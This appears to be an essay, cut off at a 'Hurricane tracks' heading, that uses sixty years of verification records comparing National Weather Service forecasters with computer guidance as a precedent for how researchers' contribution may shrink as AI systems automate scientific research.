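# Weather forecasting as a precedent for human researchers when AI automates research

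## How forecasts are made and the argument from forecasting to research

Since the 1960s, weather forecasters have worked from computer output. At national weather services, they review this output, change it where they think it is wrong, and issue the result to the public. Since 1966, the United States' National Weather Service (NWS) has compared its forecasters' accuracy with that of the forecasts supplied to them, which gives an unusually long record of what experts add to a computer's output. Now that AI systems have begun to do scientific research, that record may be a precedent for what will happen to researchers. How good a precedent it is depends on how forecasts are made and what in that process reduced the human role.

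### From observations to the official forecast

A forecast of the next day's highest temperature in Albany, New York, as the local NWS office might have made it in 2004, begins with observations from satellites, radars, weather balloons and instruments on the ground. Software discards readings that look faulty and blends the rest with the computer's earlier estimate of the atmosphere, which fills the gaps between instruments. This step, called data assimilation, produces a best guess at the present state of the atmosphere. *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication* (Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues, 2022) points out that the work is mostly automatic and that people would struggle to check so much data by hand.

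Numerical weather prediction uses physical equations to compute the atmosphere's future state from its present state. The model divides the air into a three-dimensional grid. For each box, it calculates how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture will change over the next few minutes, applies the change, and repeats the process from the new state until it reaches the forecast time. In principle, this can be done without a computer. In 1922 the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson tried to work out a forecast eight hours ahead by hand. According to Science News, it took him six weeks, and he estimated that timely forecasts would need 64,000 people calculating in one room. The method became useful in the 1950s and 1960s, when computers could finish the calculations in time, according to Eos' *The AI Revolution in Weather Forecasting Is Here*. Some processes, such as the rising air in a thunderstorm,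 are too small for a global model's grid, so modellers use approximate formulas for them. Palmer (2020), in *A Vision for Numerical Weather Prediction in 2030*, counts those formulas among the causes of the models' systematic errors.

The model's raw temperature for Albany is therefore not yet a good forecast for Albany. Post-processing, the statistical correction of a model's raw output using its past errors, removes part of the trouble, and its classic form is model output statistics, or MOS. A statistician lines up several years of the model's forecasts with the temperatures that Albany's thermometer later recorded, and fits a regression equation to the pairs. With invented numbers, the equation might be:

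high in Albany (°F) = 4 + 0.9 × (model's high) − 0.04 × (model's cloud cover in per cent)

When the model gives 50°F, the equation returns 49°F under a clear sky and 45°F under complete cloud. The equation corrects for the model's past tendency to run too warm in Albany on cloudy days, and it contains no physics. Anyone who uses it assumes that the model still runs too warm on those days.

MOS came into use early in the NWS's scoring record. When scoring began in 1966, forecasters at a national centre still used their judgement to write the forecasts that guided local offices. According to Dallavalle and Dagostaro's *Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output*, statistical equations replaced those forecasters for temperature in April 1970 and for the chance of rain in January 1972, and by August 1973 MOS supplied both. A forecaster in the Albany office who had learned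 over the years that the model predicted too high a temperature under cloud had an advantage over its raw output. A MOS equation has the same advantage, and the NWS could fit one for every city with a few years of temperature records.

Even a well-corrected run can fail badly, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors in the starting state grow. Weather centres therefore run an ensemble, a set of model runs with slightly different starting points or designs. If 15 runs out of 50 show rain in Albany, the raw chance of rain is 30 per cent. Averaging the runs cancels some of their separate errors, though Palmer objects that it also flattens the extremes, which people most need to hear about. The raw probabilities also need correcting, so a centre has to run each new version of its system over many past years to learn how it errs. Rare events remain hard to forecast. Palmer recalls a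 workshop on the 2018 floods in Kerala, India, where a speaker was proud that the European ensemble had given, a week ahead, about a 30 per cent chance of rainfall two standard deviations above normal. An Indian scientist in the room shook his head and said the actual event was closer to fifteen standard deviations above normal.

All of this reaches the forecaster as guidance, meaning any machine-made forecast that a human forecaster sees before issuing the official one. The model run behind Albany's early-morning forecast started from the state of the atmosphere the evening before, and the public forecast went out at about four in the morning. By 2004 a forecaster could choose between MOS temperatures from three models. The forecaster loads guidance into a digital map, picks one model or a blend, and edits it if something looks wrong. For example, a satellite picture might show that the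 model began with a storm in the wrong place, and that tomorrow's high should be three degrees lower. The office then issues the result as the official forecast, whether or not the forecaster has changed the guidance. Two days later, the NWS can compare the official forecast and the guidance with the temperature observed in the same city on the same day. This scoring of forecasts against later observations is called verification.

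That editing job was fairly new, since NWS forecasters mostly wrote text until the late 1990s. *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process*, by Stuart, Market and colleagues, drew on a 2004 forum of forecasters and managers and reported complaints that producing graphics and text could crowd out thinking about the weather. The 2022 article, with the same lead author, puts the worry more bluntly: "is editing automated forecasts really 'forecasting'?"

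### The argument

Scientists have begun to face a version of that question. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) uses five levels to grade automated research, in which AI systems do most of the proposing, coding, experimenting, analysing and writing. At level two a person divides and assigns the work, at level three the AI system carries out the main task under supervision, and at level five it works autonomously with human authorization. In March 2026 most work reached level three at best. That same month Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TianJi*, described a system that reads the meteorological literature, proposes hypotheses and tests them by running a weather model. In two classic cases, one on squall lines and one on typhoon tracks, it ran the experiments in a few hours without human help. By autumn AI was visibly speeding up work at the companies that build it. METR, a nonprofit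 that evaluates AI systems, examined one of them in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (between 1.1 and 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks), and that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Two weeks later METR published tests of public models by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains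 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Nobody appears to have argued in print from the record of weather forecasters to the future of researchers, so the argument below is a reconstruction. Some works come close. *AFDBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models write the technical discussions that accompany NWS forecasts, makes the comparison in the opposite direction, applying a scale meant for AI scientists (tool, co-author, founder) to forecasting. It rates its own system a tool, but predicts that a better one would turn the forecaster from author into editor. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses computer chess as the precedent for researchers. In chess, a human partner's advice was valuable while programs were imperfect, and may become neutral or harmful once the programs are strong. *Lessons from weather forecasting and its history*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws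 lessons from meteorology for forecasting in general but does not discuss research.

The predictions in the two fields are strikingly alike all the same. In 2006 Stuart and colleagues passed on the suggestion that meteorologists would become "forecast managers", who would step in at critical moments as airline pilots do. Twenty years on, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) has scientists moving from execution to "orchestration and oversight". The resemblance may mean only that people whose work is being automated reach for the same picture. To count as a reason for expecting anything, it needs an argument:

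1. As guidance improved, forecasters' added accuracy (the error they removed by revising it) shrank.
2. Forecasters' work changed in consequence.
3. Research resembles forecasting in the respects that caused these changes.
4. So, as AI systems improve, researchers' contribution to results will shrink and their work will change in similar ways.

The conclusion is about what researchers contribute and how they spend their days, not how many of them there will be. Stuart and colleagues in 2022 called it a misconception that more automation means fewer people, since people have to build, use and repair the automated systems. Eighteen of the nineteen people who planned the discussions behind their article were meteorologists, so they had a stake in the matter, but the distinction between a profession's work and its size is sound, because a profession can lose its old task without shrinking.

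Premise 1 has to be tested by measurement. The NWS has official forecasts and guidance for the same places and times, scored against the same observations, and Dallavalle and Dagostaro compared the two at 80 stations from 1966 to 2004. But their scores cover only temperature and the chance of rain. Forecasters at the 2004 forum generally thought that average errors in these everyday quantities hide what people contribute, and wanted the emphasis on "high impact" events. If they were right, forecasters' margin over the guidance could shrink on ordinary days but persist in a blizzard, and premise 1 would then be true of most forecasts but not of the most important ones.

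The evidence for premise 2 has to be historical: duty lists, staffing plans, training requirements and forecasters' own accounts, dated precisely enough to show that the work changed because the margin had narrowed. Map-editing software would have changed forecasters' work whatever the quality of the guidance, and budgets may have changed it too. NSSL's *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting*, an essay on the website of the National Severe Storms Laboratory, gave a significant probability that people would be out of the forecasting loop within 20 years, except for presentation. It called this partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because managers might look for proof that forecasters add nothing. The essay also criticizes Canada's weather service for dismantling an excellent training programme by hiring no new meteorologists. Forecasters in such a service could come to add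 less because nobody had trained them, which is not the explanation the argument gives.

Establishing premise 3 requires an explanation of why forecasters' margin would shrink, and then evidence about research, which weather data can't provide. MOS suggests that the margin shrank because part of what forecasters knew was how the model tended to go wrong. A regression could learn that too, given thousands of past forecasts with known outcomes and an atmosphere that kept behaving as it had. Forecasters also had decades to find other things to do. Research may differ on each of these points.

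A temperature forecast for Albany can be checked against a thermometer within two days. Palmer counts this as one of meteorology's great strengths, but cautions that a single failed forecast proves little in a chaotic system, so fair scoring takes many cases. Much research cannot be checked this way. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay about research on making AI systems safe, Carlsmith separates work that experiments or formal methods can check from conceptual work that they cannot, and is especially optimistic about automating the checkable kind. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) has driven recent gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. Human judgement might stay valuable in the parts of research that nobody can check,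 but it might also lose its value there without anyone being able to tell.

Solving a research problem changes the field, because people turn to another problem, whereas a correct forecast does not change the physics of the air. An AI system's past errors in research may therefore be a poor guide to its next ones. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that today's AI scientists, having learned from historical data, are better suited to incremental work than to revolutionary leaps. That may be so, but meteorology gives reason for caution about claiming such limits. In 2020 Palmer gave careful reasons, chiefly the shortage of past data, why AI would never seriously compete with numerical weather prediction seven to ten days ahead. Mukunda reports in *AI isn't built for the black swan era of bad weather* that AI weather models, which learn from past weather instead of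 solving physical equations, now match or beat the best physical models at medium range.

The third difference is speed. By 2004 the NWS could forecast tomorrow's high as accurately as it had forecast the same day's high 20 years earlier. METR has found that the length of the tasks leading AI models can complete has doubled about every four months in recent years. These two rates cannot be compared directly, but people need the same number of years to learn a new job in both cases. Faster improvement would shrink researchers' contribution sooner and make it less likely that their work changes gradually over whole careers, as forecasters' work did.

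## What it means for a person to improve on a machine's output

Suppose MOS gives tomorrow's high in Albany as 50°F, the forecaster lowers it to 47°F, and the thermometer reaches 46°F. The guidance missed by four degrees and the official forecast by one. With a season of such pairs, a weather service can average each set of misses and work out the forecasters' added accuracy:

added accuracy (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

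If MOS misses by 4°F on average and the official forecast misses by 3.6°F, the forecasters have reduced the error by 10 per cent. A figure of zero means they did no better than if they had issued the MOS forecast unchanged, and a negative figure means their changes made the forecast less accurate.

### The choice of baseline

The answer depends heavily on which baseline the formula uses. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification*, the center usually compares its official forecasts with those of a simple statistical model, run for the same storms and times. For storm tracks the model is CLIPER, which uses only how past storms behaved and how the present one has been moving. A good score against CLIPER therefore reflects the combined contributions of the satellites, the computer models and the forecasters. Measuring the forecasters' contribution alone requires a different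 baseline, the best guidance they could have issued unchanged.

Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, show how much this matters. They compared rain forecasts from the NWS's national forecasting centre in Maryland with several kinds of guidance, in the years up to 2012. For an inch or more of rain in the coming day, the same forecasters scored 20 to 40 per cent better than two American models, 5 to 15 per cent better than the main European model, and about the same as an ensemble with its past errors corrected. (The score rises with accuracy, so these are gains in the score and not cuts in error.)

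Timing also matters, because a forecaster who issues later has seen more weather. The centre's preliminary temperature forecasts for three to seven days ahead came out eight hours after one set of MOS forecasts and four hours before the next. They beat the older set by 7 to 9 per cent and the newer set by 4 to 5 per cent. The timing favoured the forecasters in the first comparison and MOS in the second, so neither is quite fair. In the rain scores, the forecasters issued their predictions three to seven hours after the raw models but only one hour after the corrected ensemble, so some of their lead over the raw models may have come from issuing later.

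### Accuracy and usefulness

In a 1993 essay on what makes a forecast good, the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated a forecast's quality from its value. Brooks and Doswell (1996) restate quality as how well forecasts correspond to observations, and value as the benefit or loss to the people who use them. Added accuracy is a measure of quality only. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) quotes Murphy's view that forecasts have no intrinsic value and acquire it through users' decisions. Correcting tonight's low from 34°F to 31°F may lead a city to send out salt trucks. Correcting it from 64°F to 61°F changes nobody's plans, but the two corrections count equally in an average. Murphy warned that the relation between quality and value is not linear, and that a forecast that scores better on a single measure of quality may even be less useful.

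In his NSSL essay on the future of forecasters, Harold Brooks showed how badly an average can mislead. In 1993, MOS temperatures for the United States were within 5°F of the observed value 85 per cent of the time, and within 10°F more than 98 per cent of the time. Brooks thought correcting a miss of 5°F or less had very little value, except near freezing. That left about one high and one low a week worth improving, and perhaps 14 of the year's 730 forecasts where a correction would make a big difference.

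He then imagined two forecasters with perfect but limited foreknowledge. Forecaster A leaves MOS alone when it will be exactly right and otherwise moves it one degree in the right direction. Forecaster B changes the forecast only when MOS is about to miss by more than 10°F, and then issues the exact temperature. On the 1993 forecasts, A's method cuts the error by 17.4 per cent and B's by 11.1 per cent. Yet hardly anyone would notice A's changes, while B prevents every miss of more than 10°F.

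Brooks used root-mean-square error, which squares each miss before averaging and so gives large misses extra weight. A plain average would favour A even more. A takes nearly a degree off the typical miss, whereas B removes misses of a little over 10°F on fewer than two days in a hundred, or roughly a quarter of a degree a day. The average makes A's trivial contribution look substantial and greatly understates B's, because B's falls on so few days.

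Brooks suggested scoring forecasters first on whether they can tell which days offer a chance to add value, and then on how well they do on those days. But he noted that the days when MOS fails are the hardest to forecast, and that the models don't help forecasters with them. Real forecasters do seem to have a little of B's talent. Novak and colleagues found that when forecasters in Maryland changed a MOS temperature by more than 8°F, they usually moved it in the right direction and cut the error by about 15 per cent. Their frequent small changes cut it by about 5 per cent.

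### Why a contribution shrinks

A forecaster who is less accurate than the machine can still improve on its forecast if the two make different mistakes. If the machine's forecast is two degrees too warm and the forecaster's is two degrees too cold, the average is exactly right. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, a 1969 paper on predictions of airline passenger numbers, J. M. Bates and Clive Granger showed that a weighted average of two forecasts can have a smaller error than either.

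Let h be the typical size of the human's error and m the typical size of the machine's (strictly, their standard deviations), and assume that neither forecast runs too high or too low on average. Let r be the correlation between the two errors, which is 1 if they always rise and fall together and 0 if one tells you nothing about the other. If the human forecast gets weight w and the machine forecast gets the rest, the average squared error of the mixture is:

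w²h² + (1 − w)²m² + 2w(1 − w)rhm

The last term grows with the correlation, because errors that move together do not cancel. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, give the weight that makes the whole expression smallest:

w = (m² − rhm) / (h² + m² − 2rhm)

The denominator is positive in all but one extreme case, so the sign depends on the numerator, which equals m × (m − rh). The human therefore deserves positive weight only if r, the correlation between the two errors, is less than m/h, the machine's error divided by the human's. A human who is more accurate than the machine always meets this condition, because m/h is then above 1 and a correlation never is. If the machine is more accurate, the human deserves positive weight only if their errors are different enough from the machine's.

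Some invented numbers show how quickly the human's contribution can vanish:

| Human error | Machine error | Correlation | Best weight for the human | Error of the mixture | Gain over the machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 2.88 | 28% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.93 | 2.99 | 25% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.96 | 2% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 2.00 | none |

The human's skill is the same in every row. Halving the machine's error cuts the gain from 28 per cent to about 2 per cent. Raising the correlation to 0.7 then removes the remaining gain, because 0.7 is above two thirds. With the old, worse machine, the same rise in correlation reduces the gain by only three percentage points. Working closely from the machine's output therefore reduces the gain only slightly when the machine is poor, but can eliminate it when the machine is good.

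In the last row, the formula gives the human's forecast a slightly negative weight, so the best mixture would lie a little further from the human's forecast than the machine's own does. Radchenko and colleagues report that people who combine forecasts usually set such weights to zero. They also found that a small mistake in estimating the errors or their correlation can change weights in this region a good deal. A weather service would therefore find it hard to tell whether forecasters whose weight was close to zero were still contributing.

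The rule also uses the same weight every day. Someone like B, who leaves the guidance alone for weeks and then replaces it, could contribute even if the best fixed weight for B's opinion were zero. To do so, B has to know on which days to replace the guidance.

Working from guidance raises the correlation between a forecaster's errors and those of the guidance, because any error the forecaster doesn't correct stays in the forecast. If MOS is four degrees too warm and the forecaster takes off one degree, the official forecast is still three degrees too warm. If the forecaster changes nothing, the two errors are identical. The National Weather Service's *The Forecaster Contribution to the Forecast Product* (1989) summarizes a study by Murphy and two colleagues of six local offices between 1980 and 1986. For day-ahead forecasts in the cool season, the correlation between forecasters' errors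 and those of MOS ranged from 0.64 for low temperatures in Oklahoma City to 0.91 for high temperatures in Phoenix. The summary describes these correlations as unsurprising because the forecasters had used MOS as guidance.

The forecasters at all six offices nevertheless passed the test, because they were more accurate than MOS in those forecasts. Over the whole study, the best mixture of the two sets of forecasts gave the forecasters an average weight of 0.66 and MOS 0.34. For cool-season highs in Atlanta and Phoenix, the best weight for MOS was statistically indistinguishable from zero, because the forecasters had already used nearly all of its useful information.

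As a machine improves, the people who use it may also check it less. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent, and experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The paper also cites an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI system read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. If these results are typical, m falls and r rises at the same time, and both changes make it harder for the human to improve on the machine's output.

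People and machines that learn from the same information tend to make the same mistakes, even when neither copies the other. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between the errors of people and language models on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and a weaker one on a group of social-science studies. The researchers tried to make the models err differently by changing their instructions, but only one of twelve combinations of instruction and task turned the correlation negative. Their theory, which is stricter than Bates and Granger's, predicts little or no gain from combining people's answers with the models' while the correlation stays positive.

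### Experiments with people and AI systems

Bates and Granger's rule describes the best possible mixture, and people may not do nearly as well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a forecaster does. The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted 370 results into Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

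On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

The rule predicts the first of these results but not the second, in which people and the AI together did worse than the AI alone. Someone with nothing to add should get zero weight, which would leave the AI's performance intact. The people in these experiments evidently gave their own judgement too much weight, or gave it weight in the wrong cases. One group of researchers used the same experimental design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the figures were 81 per cent for people,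 73 per cent for the AI and 90 per cent for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine.

The hotel reviews also illustrate the baseline problem. People alone were wrong 45 per cent of the time, the AI alone 27 per cent, and the combination 31 per cent. By the skill formula, the combination was 31 per cent better than people alone but 15 per cent worse than the AI alone. A company that made only the first comparison would conclude that its staff and software worked well together.

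It is less certain how far these losses apply to experienced forecasters. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2022–23 experiments, taken alone, showed no overall effect. Results also varied by task. Combining human and machine work reduced performance when people chose among fixed options (−0.27). For open-ended work such as writing, the estimate was positive (0.19) but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

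The participants also had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that a typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 trials and never told people whether they had been right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. Combinations did somewhat better in those conditions (0.12, against −0.17 without feedback), but neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no experiment varied the feedback to test its effect. Forecasters learn the observed temperature every day for years, so I expect, if anything, smaller losses among them than among people who judged 30 hotel reviews in a single session.

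*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) replicated the earlier analysis on newer systems, using AI agents to find and code experiments on generative AI. By October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure uses only 171 results, because the other experiments never tested the AI alone. Leaving out the experiments with unusual results reduces the loss to 0.20. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the analysis cannot establish that dividing the work was the cause.

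Both analyses measure average performance, so Brooks's objection applies to them. The 2024 paper concedes that in radiology or bail decisions it may be worth keeping people involved even when the AI is better on average, if they prevent rare but very harmful errors.

### The same measurement in research

To measure a researcher's added accuracy, a laboratory would first have to save the AI system's proposed experiment, analysis or draft before anyone changed it. The NWS already has this record because MOS produces a forecast whether or not anyone revises it. The laboratory would also need to use the strongest AI system available, since comparison with last year's model would exaggerate the researcher's contribution, just as comparison with the raw models exaggerated the rain forecasters'. And if the researcher revised an analysis a week later, after seeing new data and talking to colleagues,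 the AI system should get the same information and a chance to revise its own analysis.

Scoring the two versions is harder in research than in temperature forecasting. The forecast doesn't affect tomorrow's high, so both versions can be scored against one thermometer reading. But when a researcher rejects the AI's experiment and runs a different one, nobody learns what the rejected experiment would have found. To score that override, the laboratory would have to pay for and run both experiments, at least for a random sample of decisions. The formula works directly where the product is an estimate that a later measurement will check, or a program whose errors someone can count. For a choice of research question, experts would have to judge the results without knowing whether the researcher or the AI chose the question, and their mistakes would affect the score.

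Researchers would also have to write down their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Otherwise the laboratory could not tell agreement from copying, or estimate the correlation that determines whether a less accurate human's judgement should still be given any weight. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that people may intervene needlessly in work the AI does better and fail to intervene when the AI meets an unfamiliar case. To catch either fault, the laboratory would have to record every override and every decision to leave the work alone. A researcher who contributes as B did, say by noticing the one analysis in fifty that rests on a corrupted data file, would barely change the average. The laboratory would therefore have to score the worst errors separately and follow enough projects for some to occur.

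## How much forecasters improved on their guidance, from 1966 to 2026

The first premise of the argument is that forecasters' added accuracy shrank as their guidance improved. The longest test of this uses the NWS's own scores. Dallavalle and Dagostaro compared local offices' forecasts for 80 stations with the guidance for the same places and hours, and calculated the average size of the temperature errors in each. For rain they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better. An office that gives a 70 per cent chance of rain before a wet day scores 0.3 squared, or 0.09.

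### Local offices and MOS

Local forecasters consistently predicted high temperatures more accurately than the guidance did. Their lead varied from one winter to the next but held fairly steady in the warm half of the year. Both the forecasters' and the guidance's errors were falling, so a steady lead in degrees was a slightly growing share of the guidance's error, the opposite of what premise 1 implies. For low temperatures, the forecasters' lead was very small in the warm half of the year and shrank over the decades in the cold half. The forecasters did worst on the chance of rain about two days ahead. They had generally been more accurate than MOS on this as well, but MOS was more accurate in the last three seasons of the record, from October 2002 to March 2004.

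The guidance was also improving faster than the official forecasts. By 2004, second-day guidance was about as good as first-day guidance had been ten years before. The official forecasts had taken about 20 years to make the same gain.

Some of these changes came from the baseline, not the forecasters. Until the mid-1980s, MOS predicted the highest and lowest temperatures of the calendar day, while the offices forecast the daytime high and the night-time low. If a cold front crosses Albany at ten in the evening, the calendar day's low may come just before midnight instead of at dawn, so a forecaster could improve on MOS by converting its calendar-day low into a night-time low. When the NWS fitted new equations to daytime highs and night-time lows, errors for lows fell in both the guidance and the official forecasts. Forecasters had apparently not been making the conversion very well, although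 the NWS also changed how it estimated the observed lows at about that time.

The comparison also didn't always use the best MOS available to forecasters. From 1993 to 2002 the scores used MOS from an older model, because the scoring software collected that version. Forecasters often had MOS from other models too, so some of their lead in those years was probably over guidance they could already see was inferior. In 2002 the NWS switched the comparison to MOS from its newer global model, and the guidance's errors for temperatures two and a half days ahead dropped sharply.

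*Forty Years of NWS Forecasts* (Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth) extends the series to 2014 and adds a stronger baseline. It applies the MOS method to the main European model, which meteorologists widely regard as more accurate than the American one, and compares the results with official forecasts at 79 stations from September 2012 to September 2014. The European MOS was nearly as accurate as the official forecasts for highs and more accurate for lows, hourly temperature, dewpoint (a measure of moisture) and the chance of rain. Its advantage in temperature and dewpoint was largest for forecasts several days ahead. The official forecasts were still more accurate than the American MOS for rain, but the American MOS had been weakened by changes to its underlying model in 2010 and 2011. Those changes altered the model's typical errors, and the NWS did not refit the equations until January 2015.

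The European MOS was experimental, and the NWS planned to give it to forecasters only in mid-2015. The result therefore means that the NWS could have matched or beaten its official forecast on most of these quantities without a forecaster, not that forecasters made this guidance worse. The method also favoured MOS somewhat, because Huntemann and colleagues read the official forecast from the nearest point on a map with points five kilometres apart, while a MOS equation is fitted to the thermometer's own readings. In the mountains, the nearest point may be well above or below the thermometer. That could account for a narrow win in the Rockies, but it seems unlikely to explain a lead that grew with the length of the forecast.

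### Rain and temperature at the national centre

The effect of the choice of baseline on the trend is clearer at the NWS's national forecasting centre in Maryland. Its forecasters beat two raw American models by a wide margin when predicting heavy rain one day ahead. They beat the main European model by a smaller margin and did not beat the corrected ensemble. Novak and colleagues also tracked the margins over the raw models over time.

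Their measure was the threat score, which for an inch of rain in a day is the area where both the forecast and the observations had an inch, divided by the area where either did. A perfect forecast scores 1. The American global model's score rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012, but the forecasters' percentage lead over it stayed roughly constant. At its long-term rate of progress, the model would have needed about 13 years to reach the forecasters' 2012 score, compared with 14 years in a similar calculation for 2001. The forecasters' lead over the European model, which the centre began to score in 2008, nearly doubled in five years.

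The forecasters stayed ahead of the models because they started from the models' output. From 1993 to 2012, the correlation between their yearly score and each American model's was about 0.9. Forecasters who work this way make smaller errors as the models improve, so their lead over any single model can last for decades. In the last section's invented example, by contrast, the human's error stayed fixed while the machine's halved.

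Such a lead may also require less insight than it seems to. Beyond a day and a half, the Maryland forecasters relied almost entirely on blending models by judgement. Bates and Granger's rule implies that a sensible blend will usually beat each forecast in it, whoever does the blending. The corrected ensemble used a formula to average the American, European, Canadian and British models with an American ensemble, keep more fine detail where they agreed, and adjust the amounts for known errors. In 2012 its scores for an inch of rain were statistically indistinguishable from the forecasters', both one day and three days ahead.

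Forecasters had little or no lead over the best guidance in predicting extreme rain, although many participants in the 2004 forum of forecasters and managers expected people to matter most in high-impact events. For three inches of rain in a day, the forecasters scored much better than some of the raw models one day ahead, but no better than the corrected ensemble. Three days ahead, they had little lead over any of the guidance, and in some years a raw model beat them (the American one in 2001 and 2003, and the European one in 2009).

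Temperature followed a different course. For highs three to seven days ahead, the forecasters' lead over statistical guidance declined across three decades. Part of that decline reflects a harder comparison, because in 1998 the centre replaced the baseline, an older set of equations, with modern MOS, which also became the forecasters' starting point. The trend then reversed, and over roughly the last seven years of the record, which ends in 2012, the forecasters led MOS by about 5 per cent. Novak and colleagues suggest that this was because the centre gave its forecasters software for weighting several models and ensembles in 2004, and European output was arriving reliably by 2008. If they are right, the recovery came mostly from better inputs, which MOS, built on one American model, did not have.

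A test against those ingredients supports this reading. Over 313 days of 2012, the researchers compared the centre's temperature maps with several models, each corrected for its recent errors. The average of the corrected European ensemble beat the forecasters at five, six and seven days ahead, by a statistically significant margin. Without that correction, the European ensemble had lost to them.

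The study's best evidence for human judgement is the gain of about 15 per cent when forecasters moved a MOS temperature by more than 8°F, which suggests that they knew which days to override. But the baseline was again MOS from one American model, for highs four to seven days ahead. If MOS gave 60°F, the European ensemble gave 50°F and the forecaster chose 50°F, using the ensemble alone would have given the same gain over MOS. Novak and colleagues ask for more evidence of this skill against stronger guidance, and their results cover only two quantities and, for the corrected guidance, two years. Even so, they write that it was "premature to claim superiority by the human forecaster", and ask whether that superiority had ended.

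### Extreme heat and faulty data in Australia

Harold Brooks's hypothetical Forecaster B, who acts only on the few days when the guidance is badly wrong, would barely affect an average score. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology has found something close to a real case. *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) describes how the bureau scores its official forecasts against an automated version at weather stations across the country. The automated version is based on a blend of several models, corrected for past errors, so it is harder to beat than a raw model.

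By 2019 the bureau's forecasters were mostly issuing the automated temperatures unchanged. They still adjusted them in extreme heat and believed that this helped. But in the summer of 2019–20, Australia's "Black Summer" of bushfires, the official and automated forecasts of daily highs had practically the same average squared error.

To assess forecasts of very hot days, the bureau used a score that keeps every day but counts only the part of each error above a high local threshold, which the station's temperature exceeds about 3 per cent of the time. If the threshold is 40°C, forecasting 25°C on a day that reaches 28°C adds no penalty. The score does penalise a forecast of 38°C on a day that reaches 42°C, or of 42°C on a day that reaches 38°C. Scoring only the days that turned out very hot would reward anyone who always forecasts heat, because the false alarms would drop out of the sample.

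By this score, the forecasters added about one lead day of skill at short range, meaning their forecast was as accurate as the automated one issued a day closer to the event. The difference was statistically significant for one to three days ahead. Loveday and colleagues cite an estimate that the models gain about one lead day per decade, so the forecasters' improvement on the hottest days equalled roughly ten years of model development.

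Forecasters added even more in the south-west of Western Australia, where the automated wind forecasts were too low. The forecasts were biased because the bureau had calibrated them on data that included readings from wind gauges at non-standard heights, at some stations it did not run. Forecasters saw the bias in the scores and corrected for it throughout the winter of 2023, which gained one to two lead days of skill at short range. Automated chances of rain had also been too low, and forecasters gained half a day to a day by rescaling them region by region.

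These corrections were valuable, but once somebody had noticed the fault, correcting it took little judgement and a computer could do it. That is roughly what happened with winds on high mountain peaks, where forecasters had been greatly improving the automated forecast. The bureau's scientists asked them how, turned the technique into a program and tested it on past forecasts for the summer of 2017–18. Five to seven days ahead, the program made smaller errors than the forecasters' official forecasts, partly because people had not applied their method consistently at every range. Once the bureau had added the technique to its automated system, the forecasters' lead over the old version was no longer a measure of what they could still contribute.

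Forecasters can also make forecasts worse without knowing it. In the Northern Territory's 2016 dry season, their changes made the automated temperature forecasts less accurate, and they had no scores to check at the time. After they began leaving the guidance largely unchanged, short-range official forecasts improved by more than one day of lead time.

Loveday and colleagues built the scoring system and chose these cases to show what it could do. The cases show that forecasters sometimes improve greatly on their guidance and sometimes make it worse, but not how often they do either. The heat result comes from a single, very hot summer.

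### Hurricane tracks

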